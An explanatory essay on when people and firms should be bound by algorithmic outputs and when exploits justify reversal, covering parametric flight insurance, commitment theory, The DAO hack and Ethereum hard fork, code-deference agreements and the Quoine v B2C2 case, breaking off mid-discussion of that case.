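# Being bound by algorithmic outputs, and reversing them after exploits

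## What it means to be bound by an algorithm's output

People and firms sometimes agree in advance to accept whatever a computer program decides. The program may pay an insurance claim, place a trade, rule on a dispute or, in the newest cases, accept an offer as an AI agent. Its output is what it decides or does, and the principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that bears the result. A principal is bound when it has visibly given up, in advance, the freedom to decide differently later, which economists call precommitment. Keeping to this is harder when someone makes the program hand over money that its makers never meant to give. The principal must then either honour the output, which rewards the taker, or undo it, which shows everyone else that the promise was conditional.

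Flight-delay insurance is a simple, complete example of being bound by an algorithm's output. The French insurer AXA (2017) announced fizzy, its first parametric product to run on a blockchain. Parametric insurance pays a preset sum when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, without anyone assessing the customer's actual loss. Laurent Benichou, a research director at AXA, described the process to Sit (2017) in *French insurer adds fizz to flight delay cover*. Fizzy recorded each purchase on Ethereum, a public blockchain, where a program took in air traffic data. If the flight was more than two hours late, the program triggered compensation without a claim from the customer. Benichou said AXA had "delegated the compensation decision to an independent network".

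A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, usually with no central authority. Under the definition in *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), from the US standards institute NIST, nobody can change a published transaction while the network is operating normally. Computer operators called validators check transactions and add them to the ledger in blocks. Each block is cryptographically linked to the one before it, so older blocks become harder to modify as new ones follow, according to NIST's *blockchain* glossary entry. This linking is the technical basis of finality, the property that nobody can undo an output once the program has executed it.

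A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them when its conditions are met. If flight insurance ran entirely through a smart contract, the insurer would lock the payout in the contract on the day of sale, and the contract would later send it either to the customer or back to the insurer. AXA's Fizzy instead paid compensation into the customer's bank account, as Ledger Insights' *AXA withdraws blockchain flight delay compensation experiment* described. The contract determined whether a payout was due, but the money still had to go by bank transfer. AXA could have withheld that transfer, though doing so would have put its reputation at risk.

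The contract also needs data showing that the flight was late, but it cannot look this up. Collins's *Oracles*, a guide for Ethereum developers, explains that thousands of computers run the same contract and must all reach the same result, but they could get different results if each consulted an outside source that changed between queries. An oracle solves this by fetching the fact once and writing it to the blockchain, where every computer reads the same entry. The contract then acts on that entry even if it is false.

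Getting the entry right is difficult. *Oracle for Smart Cities*, a student project by Fok, Adams and colleagues at MIT with Singapore's central bank, examines the problem in detail for flight insurance. Two honest sources may record the same delay as 2:00:01 and 1:59:59, on either side of a two-hour threshold, so someone must decide beforehand which source counts. Asking the passengers is worse, because every insured passenger gains by reporting a delay. If everyone on board has a policy, they will all report a delay regardless of when the plane lands.

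An exploit is a use of an algorithm that its rules permit or fail to stop, and that takes value its makers did not mean to give. Chen (2020), in *Trending in China*, reports that a woman surnamed Li collected 3 million yuan (about $424,000) in insurance payouts on almost 900 flight delays. She chose flights that often ran late, bought tickets using the identity cards of friends and relatives, and kept or cancelled her bookings according to the weather. Many people online thought this was clever and legal, but opinion turned when the Nanjing police announced that she had also fabricated proof of delays. Both methods fit the definition, although betting on the weather relies on true data and overly generous terms, while fabricating proof is dishonest. Under an automatic policy, no clerk reviews documents, so a forger would have to corrupt the oracle that supplies the flight data.

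### Why anyone gives up the freedom to review

An insurer that can inspect each claim can be worse off than one that cannot, even though it can always choose to pay. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) showed why such freedom can be a handicap in *An Essay on Bargaining*. Suppose a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house he values at $20,000, but the seller knows his valuation and holds out for more. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

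The trick works only if the buyer cannot take the commitment back and the seller can see it. Schelling noticed that the first condition fails easily, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The bargaining then just shifts to the third party. His sturdier examples included time locks on bank vaults and a Yale rule that barred instructors from changing a grade once they had recorded it. Another was an agent who bargains under instructions that the other side can see and that are very hard to change. This is also a fair description of a smart contract, though Schelling wrote it sixty years earlier.

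The house buyer commits himself in order to take something from the seller, while an insurer commits itself in order to give something, which Schelling analyzed separately as a promise. Law textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges, because a firm that nobody can sue cannot borrow or sign a contract, since nobody will rely on its word. Courts have thus long served as a commitment device too. Much of the dispute over exploits is about whether code should replace courts or work under them.

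Schelling also advised leaving as little room as possible for judgement when it is time to act, and tying a commitment to things everyone can observe, even if that makes the commitment somewhat arbitrary. The two-hour threshold is arbitrary in this way. A passenger who lands 119 minutes late and misses a wedding gets nothing, while one who sleeps through a three-hour delay gets paid. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk, and because of it an output can fail to serve its purpose even when nobody has exploited the algorithm.

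In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott put the problem of broken promises in general form. A policymaker has discretion, in their sense, when it does whatever is best at each moment. They proved that this can leave everyone worse off, even if the policymaker is well informed and wants only the common good. Their plainest example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built. Once houses stand, though, it is best to protect them with dams and levees, and people who foresee this build there. A government that could bind itself never to build the dams and levees would get an empty flood plain and save the expense. Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everybody copy it, but if people expect the state to allow this, there will be fewer inventions.

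Suppose that what people do in the first period, x₁, depends on the policy they expect in the second, π₂. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose π₂ treats x₁ as fixed, and so ignores the effect of π₂ on x₁. The late choice is the best one only if that effect is zero or if x₁ makes no difference to the goal. For the insurer, x₁ is the customer's decision to buy and π₂ is the handling of claims. The insurer wants customers to believe before the sale that it will pay valid claims, but once it has the premium, it saves money by rejecting them.

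Kydland and Prescott concluded that rules should be slow to change and simple enough for anyone to notice a deviation. They suggested that new rules of monetary and fiscal policy take effect only after a two-year delay. They made an exception for emergencies, an idea that economists later developed into models of escape clauses.

Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, applied this reasoning to smart contracts. In their standard case, from 1901, a company shipped fishermen to Alaska at an agreed wage of $50 for the season plus two cents a fish. Once there, the men refused to work for less than $100, and the company gave in. One court enforced the new wage, but a higher court refused to. Later research found that the men may have had good reason to distrust the company's nets, but also that they had met other crews earning twice as much. Judges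 often cannot tell whether a revision is fair or one side has exploited the other's dependence on the deal. Holden and Malani therefore propose that the parties write penalties for backing out into a smart contract, which would collect them without a court and which neither side could renegotiate. They expect governments to tolerate this because both parties want the term when they sign, and one regrets it only afterwards. The argument is strong when one side is exploiting the other, but weaker when circumstances really have changed, because a contract that nobody can revise also blocks revisions that both sides would welcome.

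### When binding is worth its price

In a hypothetical example, the flight insurer's policy pays $200 if a flight is late, and 10% of flights are late, so the insurer expects to pay $20 per policy. Customers value each dollar of expected payout at $1.50 because they dislike being stranded without money. If the insurer always pays when a flight is late, each policy creates $30 of value at a cost of $20, a surplus of $10.

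If customers expect the insurer to find excuses for refusing half of all valid claims, they expect only $10 in payouts per policy, which they value at $15, and the surplus drops to $5. Refusals save the insurer $10 a policy in claims but lower the price customers will pay by $15, so the insurer would do better to bind itself to paying valid claims, if it could.

Against this stands the danger of false flight data. Let q be the share of policies on which a corrupted feed triggers a payout that the insurer does not owe. Each such policy costs $200, so binding now yields 10 − 200q dollars per policy. An insurer that keeps its right of review still yields $5, on the assumption that review is free and catches every fraud. Binding wins when

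10 − 200q > 5, that is, when q < 0.025.

The insurer should give up review if fewer than one policy in forty is drained, and keep it if more are. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the payout. It equals the share of flights that are late (0.1), times the customers' extra value per dollar (0.5), times the share of valid claims they expect to lose (0.5).

That last factor matters most in practice. If customers expect an insurer to refuse only one valid claim in ten, the threshold falls from 2.5% to 0.5%, and a well-regarded firm gains little by binding itself. Fok and colleagues reached the same view without the algebra, judging that the added trust was unlikely to justify the cost of a blockchain when customers buy from known insurers with good reputations. AXA withdrew fizzy because it missed its commercial targets and demand was too low, according to Artificial Lawyer's *AXA Scraps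 Fizzy Insurance Smart Contract…But Still Interested in the Tech* (2020). The withdrawal is consistent with their view but is only weak evidence about commitment itself, because European law already obliges airlines to compensate many delayed passengers, and Benichou had admitted that this reduced the product's value.

Assuming that review is free and perfect makes keeping discretion look better for an insurer than it is. Li's forgeries went back to 2015, five years before the police announcement. SHINE's *Police bust flight delay insurance scammers* described a Shanghai ring that used forged airline seals to claim on several policies for the same flight and took in more than 20 million yuan over some years. The insurers in both cases could have refused the claims but paid them. If review costs $1 per policy and catches four out of five frauds, the threshold rises to 3.75%.

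The sum also assumes that losses arrive steadily, which errs in the opposite direction. A 1% chance of losing everything gives the same q as a steady loss of 1%, but only the first can bankrupt the insurer. A single corrupted feed can drain every open policy in an afternoon. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) studied 705 exploits of blockchain systems and found that rare catastrophes dominate the losses.

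The best insurer would refuse only false claims. It would keep the whole $10 and lose nothing to fraud. But it would struggle to be believed, because a customer who is told that her claim rests on bad data cannot easily tell an honest refusal from an excuse.

### Where an output can still be stopped or undone

People can step in at several points, so "final" and "reversible" are too coarse to describe what happens in practice. The table shows what happens to the $200 from the contract's decision onwards.

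| Point of intervention | What happens to the $200 |
|---|---|
| Delay before execution | The contract waits, perhaps for a day, between deciding and paying, so that someone can spot a false feed |
| Pause | Someone switches off the contract, which holds up valid payouts along with false ones |
| Freeze | The money has left the contract but cannot move on, and nobody has yet decided who owns it |
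| Reversal | Someone with the power to do so cancels the payment or moves the money back |
| Compensation | The payment stands, and the insurer or a fund covers the loss with other money |
| Lawsuit | A court orders the recipient to repay, and the ledger stays as it was |

Some blockchains have responded to exploits with drastic measures. The operators of BNB Chain halted their whole network in October 2022 during a $570 million exploit, one of many episodes that Elem and Talmon catalogue. On the Sui network, $162 million was frozen after the 2025 theft from the Cetus exchange, and a vote then authorised its recovery. In 2016, after the theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contract, the Ethereum community moved the money back through a hard fork, a change to a blockchain's rules that splits it from any copy still running under the old ones. A customer can sue without any technical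 power, but needs a defendant who can be found. The customer may also have signed away the right to sue through code deference, an agreement to accept what a smart contract does and not to contest it in court.

An override power is a known body's authority to freeze or reverse outputs. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchain networks in which 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could gain the ability with minor changes. Even when nobody uses this power, users must trust whoever holds it, and an attacker may capture it. In Schelling's terms, it is a visible loophole, which weakens a commitment from the day the commitment is made.

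Three positions on exploits differ in how far they allow a program's outputs to be changed. The first holds that outputs are final, so whoever agreed to the program bears what it does, exploits included. The second holds that a program is a tool for carrying out an agreement, and that courts may correct its outputs as they correct other transactions tainted by fraud or mistake. The third allows a freeze or reversal only by a body and under conditions that the parties fixed in advance. ZK Nation's *Schedule 2* reflects this approach by setting out the emergency actions that particular governing bodies of the ZKsync network may take against security threats.

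## The case for treating outputs as final

People who hold that outputs are final usually say that "code is law", a phrase that began as a warning. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made it famous in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He argued that software governs what people can do online much as statutes do elsewhere, because it makes some acts possible and others impossible. A password, for example, keeps strangers out of an account whether or not a law forbids them to enter. The companies that wrote this software faced none of the checks that legislators face, and Lessig wanted the public to have a say in it. On blockchains, the phrase came to be used as a promise that a program's rules would bind everyone who used it and that nobody would interfere with the result.

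The first serious test of that promise came in June 2016, when somebody drained a third of the money from The DAO, then the best-known smart contract in the world.

### How The DAO lost its money

The DAO, short for decentralized autonomous organization, was a venture capital fund without managers. Investors sent ether, Ethereum's currency, to a smart contract in exchange for tokens that let them vote on which projects to finance. According to Gerard's *The DAO*, a scathing account of the affair, the fund raised over $150 million, about 14% of all ether, from 11,000 investors.

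A few days after the theft, the lawyer Andrew Hinkes reviewed the fund's scattered terms in *A Legal Analysis of the DAO Exploit and Possible Investor Rights*, published in Bitcoin Magazine. Under the terms on the fund's website, plain-English descriptions were only educational, and if one conflicted with the program, "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation". The website also carried a warning that investors could lose their money because of bugs. But in notes accompanying the source code, the developers denied that using it created a legally binding contract, so investors may not have been legally bound by what the code did.

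An investor could leave by "splitting", which moved her share of the ether into a child DAO, a new fund that ran the same code. The flaw was that the program paid out the share first and corrected its record of that share last. In between, it sent the investor a small reward. If the recipient was itself a program, receiving the reward made it run, and the attacker had written one that then requested the split again. Programmers call this flaw reentrancy, because a second request enters the program before the first has finished.

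Suppose the fund holds 1,000 ether and the attacker is entitled to 10. Leaving aside the tiny rewards, the balances move as follows.

| Step | What happens | Fund | Child DAO | Attacker's recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker asks to split | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | The fund pays out the recorded share | 990 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | The fund sends the reward, and the attacker's program asks to split again | 990 | 10 | 10 |
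| 4 | The fund finds the record unchanged and pays again | 980 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | Steps 3 and 4 repeat 28 more times | 700 | 300 | 10 |
| 6 | The requests stop, and the fund sets the record to zero | 700 | 300 | 0 |

A technical limit on Ethereum stopped each run after about thirty rounds. The attacker got past step 6 by moving the tokens to a second account just before the program wiped the first account's record, and then started over. If the program had wiped the record before paying, the second request would have yielded nothing.

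*Legal experts examine the DAO attack and Ethereum fork* (IBTimes UK) reports that the DAO attacker took about 3.5 million ether on 17 June. Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, valued the loss at more than $60 million. Later estimates were lower, partly because news of the theft drove the price of ether down from $21.50 to $15.

The attacker could not yet spend the stolen ether because nobody could withdraw from a child DAO until its creation period ended. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, a notice posted on the day of the theft, Ethereum's co-founder Buterin (2016) estimated that this left about 27 days. Friendly hackers used part of that time to exploit the same flaw, and the code allowed their transfers just as it had allowed the thief's. They moved the remaining ether, originally worth around $100 million, into their own child DAO so that they could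 return it to investors.

### Leave it, freeze it or take it back

Ethereum's users argued over three responses. They could do nothing, and Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Emin Gün Sirer estimated on the blog Hacking Distributed (2016) that investors would then lose between 30% and 100% of their money. They could freeze the stolen ether through a soft fork, a tightening of the rules that takes effect once most validators enforce it. Or they could move the money back through a hard fork.

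Buterin proposed the soft fork first and stressed that it would not reverse any transactions. Validators, then called miners, would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs. After *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) put the choice to the community, most validators signalled support, and the freeze was due to start on 30 June.

Two days before that date, Hess, Keefer and Sirer showed that the soft fork would expose the whole network to attack. Ethereum charges users for each step of computation, so anyone who wants to swamp the validators has to pay for it. Under the soft fork, an attacker could submit a transaction that performed a million computationally demanding steps and only then touched the stolen funds. A validator would run every step, find that the transaction was forbidden, and discard it without collecting a fee. Screening transactions in advance would not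 help, because no general method can predict what every program will do without running it. In *Security Alert*, Lange (2016) confirmed the flaw for the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind the main software, and validators withdrew their votes.

A week later, in Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016), Sirer argued more broadly that if validators who single out a contract can be made to do unpaid work, even a majority of them cannot safely do it. On this argument, finality would have depended on the system's design rather than on anyone's good behavior. Sirer acknowledged that validators could still refuse transactions based on features that take little computation to check, such as the sender's address. The design also offered no protection against a hard fork.

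Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, explained how the fork would work. At block 1,920,000, new software would move all the ether from a published list of accounts, including The DAO and its children, to a recovery contract, where investors could exchange every hundred tokens for one ether. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that the fork moved about 12 million ether this way on 20 July, without a signature from any of the accounts' owners. The fork added one transfer that the old rules would have rejected and left other users' payments since June in place, although people often describe it as a rollback.

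Wilcke wrote that "no decision is the right one" and that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could make it. The Foundation turned instead to carbonvote, an online poll weighted by how much ether each voter held. The result determined whether Geth, the Foundation's software for validators, would follow the fork by default. At the last count in Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* (2016), the poll was 87% in favor, and roughly 85% of validators, measured by computing power, moved to the new chain. Because these figures are weighted by ether and computing power, neither shows how many people agreed.

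### The people who kept the old chain

A minority kept running the old software and called the result Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on each chain, and the theft was not reversed on the old one. At first many people thought the project was a joke. Then the exchange Poloniex listed its coin, Kraken and Bitfinex followed, and validators with no stake in The DAO joined, according to Ethereum Classic's (2025) anniversary retrospective.

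On the day of the fork, the group's coordinator, who went by the name Arvicco, argued in Bitcoin Magazine's *Rejecting Today’s Hard Fork, the Ethereum Classic Project Continues* (2016) that a ledger either preserves one history or does not, and cannot be "a little bit mutable by democratic process". He estimated that 20% to 40% of the community opposed the fork. In its declaration of independence that August, Ethereum Classic (2016) called carbonvote "unrepresentative" and complained that the Foundation had described the vote as unofficial until the day before relying on it. The group also promised that nobody would reverse transactions "for any reason".

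Supporters of the fork mostly avoided arguing from broad principles. Hess, Keefer and Sirer declined to debate the ideology but called a hard fork "the cleanest, simplest, and most secure option on the table". They also noted that the victims were among the technology's earliest and most hopeful users, whose losses would set back smart contracts generally. The venture capital blog AVC argued in *Hard Forks* (2016) that such splits were bound to happen on blockchains from time to time. Mitchell (2016), in *Earl of Etherereums Case*, described the majority as making "a specific exception". Both camps saw the fork that way, but they disagreed about whether such a system could survive an exception.

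Arvicco offered the most defensible version of finality a few weeks later. In *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice* (2016), he compares the slogan to a law of physics. Gravity guarantees that a piano pushed out of a window will fall, but no judge would accept obeying gravity as a defense for killing a passer-by. Likewise, he argues, a transaction on the blockchain is final, but the legal system decides whether the recipient may keep the money. The phrase "code is law" conflates the claim that nobody should edit the ledger, which Arvicco defends, with the claim that whoever the ledger favors is entitled to the money, which he rejects.

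### What finality would protect

If nobody can reverse an output, nobody gains by lobbying, bribing or threatening people to get it reversed. This follows Schelling's logic that a threat is wasted on someone who cannot comply. In the summer of 2016, opponents of the fork complained that influential investors in The DAO were campaigning for its rescue (Fortune, 2016). Gerard adds that several leading figures at the Foundation had invested heavily or served as the fund's curators. On the other side, someone claiming to be the attacker offered validators a million ether, about $12 million, to ignore the fork. Arvicco expected subpoenas to follow, since a community that has moved money once can no longer tell a court that it is unable to.

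Even when a community treats outputs as final, its members could still agree to reverse them. Arvicco conceded in the interview that Bitcoin's limit of 21 million coins stands only because Bitcoin's users refuse to change it. Ethereum Classic's users could likewise fork their chain at any time. Their settled habit of refusing protects them by making lobbying less likely to succeed. Finality also gives the last word to whoever writes the program or chooses its oracle, so bribing a programmer before launch achieves more when nobody can undo the result.

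Finality also treats large and small losers alike. "Why does this theft get a special treatment", Arvicco asked, when other thefts had not? Gerard says code is law "until the whales are in danger of losing money" (whales are people with very large holdings). Buterin's advice on the day of the theft lends this charge some support. He told developers not to put more than about $10 million into a contract for the time being, unless the community could easily rescue the system by a hard fork. A developer could reasonably infer that the community would rescue only some contracts.

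But refusing to help any victim is a harsh form of equality, and it still favors people who can read code or hire someone to read it, because they will lose money less often. There was also a reason besides size to single out The DAO, since the stolen ether sat in one known place for weeks and no innocent third party had yet accepted any of it. Thieves usually move money within minutes, after which recovering it means taking it from someone else. A rule that returned the money to every victim whose funds were still sitting in one place would have treated like cases alike, but Ethereum had no such rule, and nobody proposed one for smaller victims who came later.

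A third argument is that people have a reason to check a program before trusting it with their savings if losses stand. Investors in The DAO had warnings. Dino Mark, Vlad Zamfir and Sirer published *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016) three weeks before the theft, and warned among other things that investors who tried to leave by splitting were open to attack. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) recounts that security auditors had already identified reentrancy as a danger for Ethereum programs. On 12 June one of the fund's promoters announced that a newly publicized version of the bug put no money at risk. The theft took place five days later, and the fork then repaid people who had ignored the warnings.

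It is less clear that investors in The DAO could have done much better. The flaw came from the way several functions interacted, and reviewers who examined them one at a time missed it. Griff Green, who worked on The DAO, recalls in Blockworks' *'Code is law,' revisited* that nobody had formal training in auditing smart contracts, because there had been no smart contracts to audit. The average investor had about $13,600 in the fund. If a thorough audit had cost $100,000, it would have been well worth buying together at nine dollars each, but not worth it for any one investor to buy alone. Finality would have put the loss on thousands of people who each had little reason to pay for an audit, while the developers, who were best placed to check the code, had disclaimed liability.

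The last argument is that people can build on outputs only if those outputs won't be reversed. Suppose the stranded passenger from the insurance example spends her $200 payout on a hotel room, and the insurer then reverses the payout. Either the hotel loses the money or somebody has to decide who does. On a blockchain, this chain of reliance can grow long in seconds because one contract's output is often another's input. Hinkes's *The Limits of Code Deference* (2021) illustrates this with The DAO's tokens, which many early investors had sold on exchanges to people who never took part in running the fund. Any remedy that altered the contract would have affected those buyers too.

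Ordinary commerce still copes with reversible payments. Shops accept cards even though a customer can dispute the charge weeks later. A shop needs to know when the risk ends, and a fixed deadline serves that purpose as well as instant finality does. Most builders also stayed on the chain that had made a reversal, which suggests that a single reversal worries them less than Arvicco predicted, although they may only have been following the Foundation and its developers. Ethereum Classic had trouble delivering the finality it promised. When an interviewer raised the chain's weak security in 2016, Arvicco asked why anyone would want to attack it. In 2019 and again in 2020, attackers gathered most of its computing power, rewrote recent blocks and spent the same coins twice.

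### What the code left out

All four arguments assume that an output is what the parties agreed to. The DAO's code was at best a partial record of that agreement. It specified that a departing investor would receive her recorded share, but not that she would receive it only once, because nobody had considered that she might withdraw it repeatedly. If someone had asked the 11,000 investors beforehand whether a member could withdraw the same share thirty times, it is hard to imagine any of them saying yes.

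Supporters of finality can reply that the investors had accepted this risk. They had been told on the website that the code would prevail over any description and that it might contain bugs. Similarly, someone who buys a used car "as is" has no complaint if the engine fails a week later. If investors could always override the code by appealing to what they had meant, the clause giving the code priority would have no effect.

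Someone who buys a car as is accepts the risk of a bad engine, but does not agree that anyone who finds it unlocked may drive it away. Hinkes doubts that most investors meaningfully agreed to particular lines of code. They bought tokens through an interface that hid the program, and nothing required them to read it. He expects a court would decide what they could reasonably have expected based on everything the promoters had told them. An investor could argue, without mentioning the code, that the fund was only supposed to give each person back their own ether. The clause that made the code supreme was also an English sentence on a website, so even someone who insists that only the code counts has to start from words outside it.

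This seriously weakens the purported attacker's claim, made citing legal advice, to have earned the money. Later prosecutions, such as Avraham Eisenberg's, asked juries to consider whether an exploit that code permits can be a crime. Arvicco's narrower position is still defensible because he left the remedy to the courts. He could agree that the code misstated the deal and still object to editing the ledger.

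But the victims of the June 2016 theft needed someone to sue, and the attacker was anonymous. Leaving the matter to the legal system would in practice have left the ether with the thief. The fork recovered it within five weeks. Hinkes knows of no court that decided an investor's claim over the theft.

### Did one rescue lead to another?

Arvicco had predicted that, with the precedent set, it would be "so much easier to make another bailout" when the next big contract failed. That failure came sixteen months later, in November 2017. Parity, a company that made Ethereum software, offered wallets that needed several people's approval to spend, and hundreds of these wallets relied on one shared contract for their working code. The developers had left that contract without an owner, so a user was able to make himself its owner and trigger its self-destruct function. About 513,000 ether, worth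 about $150 million at the time, could no longer be withdrawn from the wallets.

In April 2018 Afri Schoedon, who worked at Parity, proposed EIP-999. It would have used a hard fork to restore a corrected copy of the shared code at its old address, so that the owners could reach their money. On its merits this was an easier case than The DAO, because nobody disputed who owned the ether, there was no thief to take it from, and no other user would have lost money. But in a vote weighted by ether, about 55% opposed the proposal and about 39% supported it. Ethereum never adopted it, and the money is still stuck.

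So the slippery slope did not materialize on Ethereum, at least in the form Arvicco described. The first rescue seems to have made the second harder, because many people who had accepted one exception wanted it to remain the only one. A single refusal proves little, and validators and councils on other networks have since stepped in several times. The comparison better supports the complaint about unequal treatment. The DAO's losses fell on thousands of investors who together held a large part of the currency, while Parity's fell mainly on a few hundred wallets, including one that held the funds of a project by Parity's own founders. Parity's loss was larger in dollars, but only the DAO's investors, who had more votes, got their money back.

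Fabian Vogelsteller, an early Ethereum developer, observes in the Blockworks piece that if people build something that truly nobody owns, nobody can fix it when it breaks.

### Promising not to sue

Finality on the ledger is worth less if a disappointed user can sue whoever received the money and win it back. Some ventures therefore ask their members for code deference, an agreement to be bound by the code's output. Hinkes's *The Limits of Code Deference* surveys the ways to get it.

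An encouraging precedent comes from the decades before blockchains, when firms in shipping and manufacturing began ordering goods by messages between computers. They signed paper agreements not to contest a contract merely because machines had made it, and hardly any firm did so. These agreements covered only how a contract was formed, and did not commit the firms to accept a result that neither had wanted.

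The DAO had relied on obscurity, with no company, officers or list of members, so a plaintiff would have struggled to find a defendant. Hinkes thinks this could have backfired, because a court might well have classed the fund as a general partnership, in which each partner is liable for all of its debts. Any investor who was identified could then have had to pay them all.

Two later funds registered as companies in Delaware and put their terms in writing. MetaCartel Ventures adopted "Qualified Code Deference". Its members accept the program's outputs as binding and sign a covenant not to sue, which is a promise not to bring even valid claims. Anyone who breaks the promise owes damages, including the other side's legal costs. Members also waive California's legal protection against giving up claims they do not yet know about. If the program malfunctions in one of several listed ways, the fund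 freezes the affected assets and the members vote on what to do. Members may still sue over losses from such a malfunction if it involved fraud or willful misconduct, or if the law does not let them waive the right to sue.

The agreement of The LAO, the other fund, treats whatever the program does as a decision that a majority of members has approved in writing, and forbids challenging a decision solely because a program made it. A member could still argue that the program had recorded the vote wrongly, much as one might ask a court to correct a clerk's error in a deed.

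Hinkes also considers measures that he had not seen anyone use. Members could agree that the program's outputs are not part of what they were promised, which might defeat a claim for breach of contract but would leave other kinds of claim open. Or a fund could dissolve itself and refund everybody as soon as one member sued, on the model of mutually assured destruction. Members who were doing well would then have a strong reason to settle with the unhappy one. But a member who had lost money on ordinary investments would also have a reason to invent a dispute to get a refund.

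None of this can stop a lawsuit, because a covenant not to sue is a contract, and somebody has to go to court to enforce it. It gives the defendant a counterclaim after the suit has begun. Only a judge's order can make a court refuse to accept a case, and judges reserve such orders for people who repeatedly file abusive suits. The covenant may also fail. American courts reject private dispute procedures that they find unfair, parties cannot waive the duty of good faith, and a covenant does not bind an outsider who bought tokens on an exchange and never signed it.

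Even a weak suit can do harm, because litigants generally have to preserve evidence, and for a venture made of smart contracts this could mean halting programs that nobody has the power to halt. Hinkes concludes that "perfect code deference is, for now, an impossible dream", but he thinks the attempt is worthwhile because it makes suing more expensive and gives members cheaper ways to settle.

He sets a high bar. Hardly any contract can stop someone from filing a lawsuit, but businesses rely on contracts anyway. A MetaCartel member who would have to pay both sides' lawyers will usually accept a bad output unless it has cost her a great deal. This deterrent is weakest after a large exploit, when a claim is worth more than the penalty for bringing it, and those are the cases that finality was supposed to settle. MetaCartel's founders evidently anticipated this, since their agreement provides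 for a freeze and a vote when the code goes badly wrong.

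## The case for letting courts correct outputs

Courts held people to the outputs of machines long before blockchains existed. In an English case from 1971, Lord Denning reasoned that a car park operator makes an offer by keeping a ticket machine ready to take money, and that the driver accepts by paying. In 2007 another English court considered insurance policies that software had priced and issued without anyone at the insurer looking at them. It held that the policies bound the insurers, who had chosen to make contracts this way. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the best-known judgment on trades between algorithms, draws on both cases.

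On this view, an output carries out an agreement but does not replace it. If the output departs from what the parties agreed, a court can order whoever gained to pay the money back, even if nobody can alter the ledger. But the same law lets a court enforce an output. In *Quoine*, the judges held a cryptocurrency exchange liable for reversing trades that its faulty software had triggered.

### What contract law adds to code

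Nobody can write a contract that provides for everything. In *Law and the Blockchain* (2019), Usha Rodrigues describes how the law ordinarily copes. When something happens that the parties did not foresee, or they disagree about a term, a court supplies a rule. Some of these rules apply only where the parties are silent, and others apply whatever they wrote. People write the code on a blockchain, so unforeseen events still happen there, but the program keeps running. Rodrigues says that it lacks a "legal intervention point", a place where a judge could step in.

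Like Hinkes, Rodrigues thinks that The DAO was legally a partnership, but she expects that in practice pseudonyms will protect investors from its debts. She is describing a practical limit on the law and does not argue that it should stay out. The law can still reach people who promote a venture under their own names, as well as the recipient of the money, if someone can find him. A court that orders him to repay fills the gap much as it would in a paper contract. As Arvicco had argued, a court can decide who keeps the money without anyone changing the ledger.

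Before deciding that, a court has to work out what the code meant. The Law Commission's *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021), from the law reform body for England and Wales, proposes that the court ask what a "reasonable coder" would think the code instructed the computer to do. In its example, a program is supposed to send 10 ether a week from Bob to Alice, but an unforeseen upgrade to the programming language makes it send only five in the third week. If code means whatever the computer does, Bob has kept his promise, and no malfunction could put him in breach. Under the reasonable coder test, Alice can at least argue that he owes her another five ether.

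This test is most useful when the source code is sound and something else goes wrong. The DAO's flaw was in the source code, and a coder who read it closely enough would have seen that it allowed repeated withdrawals. The investors would instead have had to rely on context, which the Law Commission also lets courts consider, such as the fund's description of what a departing member would receive.

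If interpretation does not help, a court may imply a term that the parties left out, set a contract aside for mistake, or order the return of an unjust enrichment, which is a gain at someone else's expense that the recipient has no legal ground to keep. Quoine asked the court to do all three.

### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also did about 98% of the market-making there, posting offers to buy and sell so that customers would have someone to trade with. A program set the prices of these offers based on prices at other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match, so it lost its market data and stopped posting offers. The alert that should have reported the fault was off.

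B2C2, another market-maker, calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange, and its software could not run when there were no offers. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had therefore given the program a preset price to use in that case. He first set it very high, then lowered it to 50 bitcoin for one ether and finally to 10, compared with a market rate of about 0.04.

Over six days, trading used up most of the remaining offers. The exchange valued customers' positions using the offers still on its books, and on 19 April it calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine might be unable to repay. It automatically bought ether for them, starting with the cheapest offers and moving up until it reached B2C2's. It did not check whether they could pay. One of them, the trading firm Pulsar, had about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange sold 3,000 on its behalf.

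B2C2 sold 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. The Block's *Crypto market maker B2C2 wins case against Quoine* puts the profit at $3.7 million at the time. Boonen saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine at 6:15 with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and moved the bitcoin back.

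### Why the reversal was a breach

B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won at trial and on appeal. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible" once the exchange had notified the user. Quoine argued that this bound only its users. The Singapore Court of Appeal found no such limit in the wording.

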